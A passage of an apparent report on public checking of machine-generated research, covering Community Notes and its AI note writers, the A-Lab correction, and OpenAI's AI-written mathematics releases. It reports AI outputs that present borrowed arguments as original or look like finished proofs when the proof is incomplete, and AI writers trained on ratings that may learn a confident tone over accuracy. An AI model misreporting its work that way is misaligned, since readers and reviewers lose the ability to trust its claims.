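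The volunteers' reviews were also worse than those by referees whom an editor had chosen. For the same papers, two assessors gave the volunteers' reviews an average of 2.13 out of 5 and the referees' reviews 2.84. The assessors often disagreed about individual reviews, but each gave the volunteers lower scores overall. The trial's rules required editors to make their decisions before they saw the volunteers' reviews. Volunteers therefore had to sign criticism that could not affect the outcome, so the trial may underestimate how many people would take part in a system that used their reviews.

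*Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* has had more success since 2001 by adding public comments to invited review. After a quick screening, the journal posts each manuscript online for eight weeks. Invited referees publish their reports alongside it, any registered scientist can comment, and the authors reply. An editor then handles revisions and makes the decision as usual.

Pöschl (2012), in *Multi-Stage Open Peer Review*, reports that about one paper in five gets a comment from someone the editor did not invite, compared with about 1–2% at other journals, including those that allow online comments only after publication. Controversial papers can attract 30 comments or more. Every comment stays in the public record and other researchers can cite it, so commenters get some credit.

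Pöschl, an advocate of this system, argues that the prospect of public criticism discourages careless submissions. The journal rejected about 15% of submitted papers, compared with around half at similar journals, and was still among the most cited in its field. The low rejection rate could also reflect more lenient editors.

Even at this journal, four papers in five relied entirely on invited referees. In *Survey on open peer review*, 85% of respondents agreed that people are more likely to review if invited. *Guidelines for open peer review implementation* therefore recommends public comments as a supplement to invited review. It is also difficult to get machine-generated papers reviewed. Even the volunteers recruited for FARS left some of its papers unreviewed.

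### How Community Notes combines ratings

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each proposed note, and an algorithm uses their ratings to determine whether X shows it to everyone. A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp control which notes appear, so the algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other rate as helpful.

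In its basic form, the published algorithm predicts each rating with the formula

*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *r̂*ᵤₙ is the rating the algorithm predicts person *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. The baseline for all ratings is *μ*, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is in general. The rater's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ, and *f*ₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. Their product is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it suits the opposite one. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the algorithm has allowed for viewpoint.

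The algorithm receives no information about anyone's politics. It estimates all of these values together by finding the ones that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the basic model, a note qualifies for display when *i*ₙ reaches 0.40. The live system adds other models and checks.

Suppose *μ* is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. This example leaves out the penalty.

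| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the +1 camp | 50 people, average 0.8 | 90 people, average 1.0 |
| Ratings from the −1 camp | 50 people, average 0.8 | 10 people, average 0.2 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Appeal to one side, *f*ₙ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shown? | Yes | No |

Note B has the higher average only because it appeals mainly to one side and more people from that side rated it. The formula gives 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 for a rater in the +1 camp and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 for one in the −1 camp.

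Unlike the NeurIPS model of review scores, the Community Notes model accounts for bias that a whole group shares, but it does not remove mistakes that both sides make. People with opposite politics may be equally unable to check a proof. A true note may also never appear if it offends one camp. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging for claims that readers can compare with a reliable source, but new research results often have no such source.

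### AI-written notes

Volunteers can write only a limited number of Community Notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included members of the Community Notes team, proposed letting language models write notes too. Only people would rate the notes, and their ratings would help train the models. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

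A new AI writer must first pass a test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of them need working links, and at least 98% must pass an abuse filter. A third check uses a model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find the notes helpful.

After that, the number of notes the writer can submit each day depends on its *hit rate*, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes, including undecided ones. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. With 25 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful and 70 undecided, the rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500. Notes on posts that few people have rated don't count against the writer.

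Triage based on the author's record protects raters from large numbers of bad notes without banning AI. Curl's maintainers could not achieve this with their bug bounty.

#### How ratings change the writer

The most productive AI writer is the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes team itself. Miller and colleagues describe how ratings affect its work. It uses earlier outcomes to choose posts likely to get a helpful note. One of its two writing models is a version of xAI's Grok that the team trained on notes people had found helpful. Other models then try to predict which drafts will fail, and one compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures.

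After submitting notes, the system checks every minute for new ratings, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It can delete a note after only three ratings if confidence in the prediction is high enough.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed as helpful. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as helpful as everyone else's, and they received only 22% of all ratings. The daily number of helpful notes from people and AI combined rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

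Part of this success comes from choosing easier posts. In the largest feed, the selection filter discards about a quarter of the posts on which a human-written note eventually succeeded. Deleting notes early also saves raters' time, but it gives a handful of people a lot of influence and may remove a note that would later have won over the other side.

Another AI writer had more mixed results. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) found that 13.1% of its notes earned helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes, but only 1.1% were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes. Its notes appeared later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Miller and colleagues report that its notes did better than the human average once Li and Bakker adjusted for this.

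Neither evaluation is fully independent. The first comes from X's own team, and Li and Bakker had worked with members of that team on the 2025 proposal.

#### What the results leave open

Miller and colleagues measured whether people found the notes helpful but did not check whether the notes were true. Training on ratings should make notes more accurate if raters open the links and compare them with the post. If raters mostly respond to a confident tone and a respectable-looking source, the same training could teach the AI to write confidently and cite such sources. Someone would have to check a sample of the AI-written notes against the evidence to find out which is happening.

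The effect on human writers is also unclear. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI-written proposals. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI note, liked it and decided they had nothing to add. But on posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. Some people who would have written a better note may not have done so because one was already there. A trial that kept AI writers away from a random set of posts could measure this.

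Raters are still the scarce resource. A note effectively needs ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of the undecided notes have fewer. AI can write more notes, but each one needs ratings from the same pool of volunteers.

### The A-Lab dispute

Outside specialists examined the output of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, after it had passed peer review. The lab uses software to choose chemical compounds, plan how to make them and interpret the results. The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, reported 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days.

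The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powdered sample scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compares the pattern with the one the intended compound should produce. Different crystal structures can give similar patterns, so a good match does not always show what is in the sample.

Solid-state chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, examined the reported products and argued in 2024 that none of them was a new material. They thought the automated analysis was unreliable. They also pointed out that the predictions assumed each element had its own fixed place in the crystal. When elements can share places, a supposedly new compound may be a version of a known one.

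Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in an *Author Correction* (2026), more than two years after publication. They wrote that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

To check the identifications, they analysed the diffraction patterns again by hand. They removed one of the 41 successes because they had mistakenly included the compound in the training data. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36, and the other four were inconclusive. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis.

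Both sides could claim some support from this. The laboratory had apparently made most of its target compounds, which is a considerable achievement for a machine. But readers would have taken "novel" in the title of a *Nature* paper to mean new to science, and the correction withdraws that claim. Rerunning the software would have confirmed the original matches without raising either objection, because finding the problems required people who knew what else could produce the same pattern.

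### What successful public review has in common

Public review worked best when a person could check one small thing. A Polymath contributor could improve one estimate, and a reader on PubPeer could compare two images. The surgery journal asked for a report on a whole manuscript, and hardly anyone wrote one. This suggests publishing a machine-generated paper's claims separately, each with a link to the relevant code or data, before inviting the public to comment.

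Claims are easier to check, and criticisms easier to confirm, when the evidence is visible. But only people with the relevant expertise can use much of it. The A-Lab's critics needed to know crystallography, and no number of ratings from people without that knowledge would have replaced their analysis. A rule like the one behind Community Notes might still help if scientific reviewers were split into rival schools, as long as each school included people able to judge the claim.

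Of the conditions, credit for checking has the weakest evidence. Commenters at *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* can take credit for their published comments, but most PubPeer critics get no professional reward, and some of them find hundreds of errors anyway. Polymath participants also worked for months knowing that it might not help their careers. Interest in a famous problem or anger at apparent fraud can replace credit for a while, but neither is likely to keep people reading hundreds of routine papers from a research agent.

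Finally, there has to be a way to act on what the public finds. Community Notes publishes a note automatically once its ratings meet the program's criteria. A journal relies on an editor, who may take years or do nothing. A machine-generated paper posted online may not have an editor, so the AI system's developers would need to name a person who must answer serious criticism and correct or withdraw the paper when the critics are right.

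## Public checking of AI-written mathematics

A proof contains most of the evidence needed to check it. A reader needs time and knowledge of the subject, but no laboratory or access to anyone's data, so mathematics should suit public review better than most subjects. Since October 2025, a series of announcements, most of them from OpenAI, has tested that expectation.

### Old solutions announced as new

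In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. The Decoder reports that Bloom objected right away. His site lists a problem as open when he personally does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

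The solutions may well have been correct, and finding them was useful because the literature on some of these problems is scattered and uses inconsistent terms. Only the claim that they were new was false. One person who knew the subject could show that in a short reply, without finding an error in a proof, and OpenAI's staff could have asked him before they posted.

### First Proof

The episode left open whether a language model could prove something that was not already in print. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried to find out by posting ten problems from their own research whose proofs they had not published. They called the challenge First Proof and gave everyone about a week to solve the problems.

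In the organisers' own tests, language models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed. An archived copy of Martin Hairer's website also contained a sketch of his solution to another problem, but the models could not fill in the gaps. Many outside entries looked convincing at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

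OpenAI entered an unreleased model in First Proof. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that six of its ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI put the number at five or more and conceded that the proof of problem 2 was wrong. The company had believed that proof until the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis changed its view.

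OpenAI's staff had also helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to clarify some steps after experts commented. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. The entry is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do alone.

#### The second round

Nobody formally graded the first round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test that the organisers ran themselves in May and June. They collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages and first tried them on several public models, none of which solved any of them.

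The organisers then tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams had built on top of public models. Each system got the problems once and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions the systems returned, knowing the systems only by random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. At least two specialists reported on each solution, and the possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and rejection.

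For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two grades. For two more, the best attempt needed major repairs. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry. One solution, to a problem about random processes, took a different route from the human proof and impressed the referees.

The score of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems, so it overstates what any one of them could do. It also can't be compared directly with February's two out of ten, because the problems, models and rules had changed. First Proof has accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it published the solutions, referee reports and logs, so other mathematicians can check the grades.

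The referees' comments matter more for public checking than the score. The referees repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine parts in great detail but the hardest step only briefly, sometimes by calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that did not contain the result. A reader who checks a few pages at random will mostly see the detailed parts and may be reassured.

Several solutions to problem 2 also copied phrasing, terminology and even labels from an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

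### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Reporters were wary. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a TechCrunch story that mentioned Weil's posts from seven months earlier.

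This time OpenAI had shown the argument to outside mathematicians in advance. Nine of them checked it and wrote an explanation for their colleagues. Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath projects, called the result a milestone in AI mathematics.

Other researchers soon began to use the disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on it, including one on a related conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. OpenAI chose the list, but these papers are better evidence of the result's value than praise on the day of the announcement. People who build on an argument have a strong reason to understand it, and they may notice if it fails.

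In June, mathematicians, computer scientists and historians responded to the result with the Leiden Declaration, a set of proposed rules for the field. Scientific American reports that they asked researchers to disclose their use of AI and put every paper through peer review.

### Ten results with machine-checked proofs

On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results, in subjects ranging from group theory to cryptography. A version of its next model, Astra, had found the arguments. Staff used the model to write them up, and the model then formalized each proof in Lean. OpenAI credited the mathematics to the model and took responsibility for its correctness. It put the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had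 spent money on without success.

Mathematicians had few objections to the proofs themselves. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes their complaints, which were about credit. One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. He called this systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

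Another result shows that some groups lack a property called soficity, which means that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first. He and his colleagues then traced the key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. The announcement had said that no progress had been made on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. OpenAI later changed that wording.

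OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Miller thinks the omissions were deliberate, but they could have been accidental. A model may reproduce an argument from its training data, or arrive at it independently, without its users realizing that someone else had already made it. Users would still have to search the literature before calling the idea new.

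Lean could not have detected any of this, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a valid argument is borrowed or whether a press release describes a problem's history accurately. As with the Erdős problems, specialists who knew the earlier papers found the mistake within days.

### The release of 6 October

In September, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result and then said that the same internal model had solved more than 100 other open problems, but did not say which. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sorted them into 372 families. A family may contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

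The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced most of the results with one fixed procedure, using on average as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One exception is a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. It claims that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. A person edited that paper to make it easier to read.

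If each family answered one problem, OpenAI would have published solutions to about 9% of the problems it tried. This figure is not a success rate, because the other 91% may include correct but minor results as well as failures. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company released only the results it judged significant. Some of the questions are also so specialized that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

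#### How the repository handles corrections

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. When it corrects one, it posts a new version and keeps the old one public, so a mathematician who used the first version of a theorem can find out what changed. It says it will withdraw any manuscript it cannot repair, and each withdrawn paper carries a notice explaining the gap. But OpenAI runs the repository, so it decides which criticisms lead to a correction.

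#### What Lean covered

At release, 127 of the 372 problems (34%) came with Lean code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a later figure of about 42% of the main results (roughly 156). OpenAI promised to add more. Even when the main result in a family of papers is certified, Lean may not have checked the companion papers.

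A certificate also applies only to the formal version of a proof. On the day of the release, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge published a study of the earlier Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean code did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but Lean has not checked the argument that readers of the paper would study to learn why.

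Hansen's study appeared four weeks after one of the most closely watched announcements in the subject's history. A similar mismatch in a less famous family could go unnoticed for much longer.

#### The sign error

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction from it. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that none of the papers in this cluster had a Lean proof. A proof checker would almost certainly have rejected the faulty step.

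OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts at about the same time, repairing proofs, correcting statements, spelling out assumptions and dependencies, and updating one obsolete citation. The changes range from trivial to serious, and accounts of them differ. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in The Conversation that some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

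Accounts also differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts with finding the error. The episode is evidence of fast public review only if outsiders found the error. If OpenAI's audit found it, the company could have run that audit a day earlier.

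The response was good by the standards of scientific publishing. Journals that retract a paper after criticism on PubPeer take about a year and a half on average. OpenAI took a day, and it also traced the error through the papers that depended on it, which is easier when one organisation owns them all.

The small number of withdrawals doesn't show how common serious errors are unless we also know how many manuscripts specialists have read closely. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and *Infobae* was still reporting only those three at the end of November. If 5% of the 722 manuscripts, or 36, had a serious error and specialists had closely read a tenth of the collection, they would find about four bad papers. They would also find about four if 1% had such an error and they had read half of the collection.

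Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks most of the results will turn out to be correct or repairable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the papers without a Lean proof.

#### What specialists thought of the papers

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take a long time to accept the results.

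If Buzzard meant one in 30, that would be far below the share for the whole release, which suggests that Lean coverage is uneven across fields. If he meant one of the seven, the difference could easily be chance. It may matter more to anyone organising a review that an expert had to look through 30 papers to find seven he considered worth his attention, before checking any proofs.

The papers are hard to read. Many are more than 100 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, at about 40 pages, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Lee describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems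 and could not understand it.

Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release. Its answer described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination, but a model's answer is weak evidence either way.

Others were more positive. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better than before, so the complaints in August may have had some effect. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a human would have won an instant Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, for the Riemann result. His comment was about the result's importance if it is correct, not about whether he had checked it.

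### The advisory group's recommendations

OpenAI had taken advice on how to publish the collection. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists signed an open letter accusing AI companies of using open problems as benchmarks at the expense of mathematics, and more than 8,000 colleagues also signed. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

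AGMAI's nine members include Gowers and Hairer, and none accepts payment for the work. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. The group can give advice but cannot make a company follow it.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared a week before the manuscripts and drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It first calls on companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If companies continue anyway, it recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. It assigns the company further duties if nobody understands the paper yet.

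OpenAI said that it had drawn on this advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* noted that it had left some of it out, and the release matches the recommendations only in part:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and write each proof like an ordinary paper | Published papers of very uneven quality and promised better citations and explanations in future |
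| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, kept old versions and said it was looking for alternatives |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Left out the model's name and the prompts, summarized the reasoning for ten families and gave an average for computing |
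| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state how far each one has got | Supplied Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems and said that other results might contain errors |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems but no list of failures |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results, and let independent institutions distribute the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences but gave no dates |

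Some of these gaps make it harder to check the theorems, and others make it harder to check what OpenAI says about its model. A mathematician can check a proof without seeing the prompt, but needs the prompt to judge the claim that one agent solved the problem after one prompt. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model themselves.

The prompt could also help explain the errors. *thezvi* quotes a line from it saying that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". Such an instruction may keep a model from giving up too early, but it may also lead the model to write what looks like a finished proof when it has not proved the result. A list of the failed attempts would help show how often that happened.

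The choice of repository is probably the more important departure for finding errors. AGMAI wanted a place where readers could comment on each paper. Mathematicians have instead published their objections in magazines, on social media and in separate studies. Readers of a manuscript may therefore not know that an expert has already questioned it.

The advisory group did not confirm the breakthroughs, although *Engadget* reported that it had. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes the group as saying that its involvement did not validate the results and that publication was only a first step towards understanding them. Readers can easily mistake advice on how to release a paper for approval of its claims.

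### The argument over releasing everything at once

The best argument for the October release is that the alternatives were worse. In September, OpenAI claimed more than 100 solutions without showing any, and mathematicians complained that they could not assess such a claim. Someone working on one of those problems also had no way of knowing that a solution might already exist. AGMAI itself wants companies to publish significant results as soon as possible, provided they do so responsibly.

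On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of modern physics. OpenAI has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. This spares everyone else from reading a proof that may be wrong, but five people may miss an error that a larger group would catch. Until the committee finishes, mathematicians cannot check the proof or learn from it.

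Publishing early also lets people choose what to read. An expert can read just the three or four papers in her own field, report a mistake and see the correction in a public record. The work that followed the unit distance result suggests that this could be very productive, although those researchers started from a proof that nine mathematicians had already explained.

The objection is that OpenAI has passed most of the checking on to people it does not pay. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 550 referees. This estimate is too low, because the First Proof referees could study one problem and then grade several solutions to it, while OpenAI's families cover hundreds of different problems and include much longer papers. The reviewer shortage that conferences face is worse here, since only a handful of people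 may be able to follow a given proof.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with about 750 members, made this complaint more harshly. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports a statement in which the association called the publication of over 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so a better-organised release would probably not have changed their minds. But mathematicians who support the use of AI in their field can also object to checking a company's proofs without pay.

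A second objection would apply even if every proof were correct. The Fields medallists argue in their letter that mathematicians pursue hard problems partly for the techniques and new questions the attempt produces. A correct proof that nobody can read may end the search for a solution without producing either. Lean makes this problem worse, because it can establish that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why.

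As a compromise, Townsend suggested releasing the Lean-checked manuscripts first. This would have kept the sign error out of the first batch and let readers concentrate on whether each formal statement matched its paper, whether the result was new and whether the argument taught them anything. The wait need not have been long. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's system formalized and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours. Other proofs may take far longer, especially in fields where few of the basic definitions exist in Lean, so requiring Lean checks before release could delay some good results for months. Among those, OpenAI could at least start by checking the papers that others depend on, since one error there can undermine several results.

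People still have to read AI-written mathematics to check it, and universities give them little credit for doing so. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends connected, curated repositories, reusable libraries of formal proofs, and credit for people who take part in large collaborations. It also warns that the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty.

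## How reviewers and researchers come to follow one another

A mathematician who hears that an expert has approved a proof will probably read it less sceptically. This is often sensible, because the expert may have noticed something she would miss. It becomes a problem when the next reader counts her approval as a second piece of evidence. Reviewers or researchers are *herding* when they follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence. Economists showed in 1992 that perfectly rational people can do this.

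### How a cascade starts

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person's tip cancels hers, so he falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. He would have gone there whichever restaurant his tip favoured, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and also goes to A. All 100 people end up in A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

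*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes an *informational cascade*, which begins when a person's best decision no longer depends on her own evidence. The paper's simplest model also applies to reviewers. Suppose that half of all papers are good and that a reviewer's own reading is right 70% of the time. The reviewers judge a paper one after another, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

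1. The first reviewer follows her own reading.
2. The second reviewer can infer what the first one thought. If he agrees, he gives the same verdict. If he disagrees, the two readings cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first. If they match, a cascade has begun.

The third reviewer follows two matching verdicts even when her own reading disagrees. Suppose that both verdicts were acceptances. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595 for a good paper and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195 for a bad one, so the odds are about 3 to 1 that the paper is good. If the third reviewer's own reading is negative, the odds fall to 1.3 to 1, which is still a 57% chance that the paper is good, so she accepts it anyway. The fourth reviewer knows that she would have accepted it either way,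 so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

A good paper therefore has a 59.5% chance of starting the right cascade with its first two reviewers and a 19.5% chance of starting the wrong one. In the other 21% of cases, the next two reviewers start again. The wrong cascade wins in the end with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%. If *p* is the chance that one reading is right, the general formula is

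chance of the wrong cascade = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

The table compares this with reviewers who judge alone and then take a majority vote.

| One reading is right | One reviewer errs | A long sequence errs | Three independent reviewers err | Eleven independent reviewers err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
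| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Three reviewers working independently do better than a sequence of any length in which each reviewer sees the earlier verdicts. An editor who saw ten acceptances in a row and treated them as independent would put the odds that the paper is good at nearly 5,000 to 1. The real odds are still about 3 to 1, because only the first two verdicts contain any information.

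For the same reason, a little new evidence can overturn a cascade. If two more people published negative readings of their own, the odds would fall to about 0.6 to 1, and the next reviewer would have good reason to reject. A single rerun of the code could be enough to overturn the cascade, because it is usually stronger evidence than one person's reading.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use their own submission to a journal as an example. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should think less of it, and a third referee who learns of two rejections should think less of it still. Acceptance ends the process, so only rejections can build up, and a good paper could become unpublishable. Making authors disclose earlier rejections would make it harder to send a bad paper to journal after journal until one accepts it by chance, but one mistaken rejection could then count against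 a good paper at every other journal.

The model's result is pessimistic because reviewers see only one another's yes-or-no verdicts. If they could also see one another's evidence, that evidence would accumulate, and a long enough run of contrary evidence would reverse a wrong verdict. The model probably fits star ratings and "accepted" labels, which contain almost none of that evidence, better than written reviews, which contain some.

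### Songs, estimates and comments

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested social influence on 14,341 people, most of whom they recruited through a website for teenagers. The participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, so they could see how popular the same songs became in each.

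In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose alone. The winners also differed more from one world to another than chance would explain. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

The researchers first showed each participant the songs in a grid, in random order. When they repeated the experiment with the songs in a single column and the most downloaded at the top, both inequality and unpredictability increased. The layout changed as well as the order, but the result is a warning to any repository that lists papers by score. In another experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray* showed some of its 12,207 participants a false ranking in which the least popular songs seemed to be the most popular.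 For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

These experiments don't show that influence makes people less accurate, because nobody can be wrong about which song they like. Estimating a quantity is a better test because there is a right answer. Lorenz and co-authors argued in 2011 that social influence can undermine the accuracy of a crowd. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people who see others' answers move towards the common ones, so the group seems to agree even if its answer is far from the truth.

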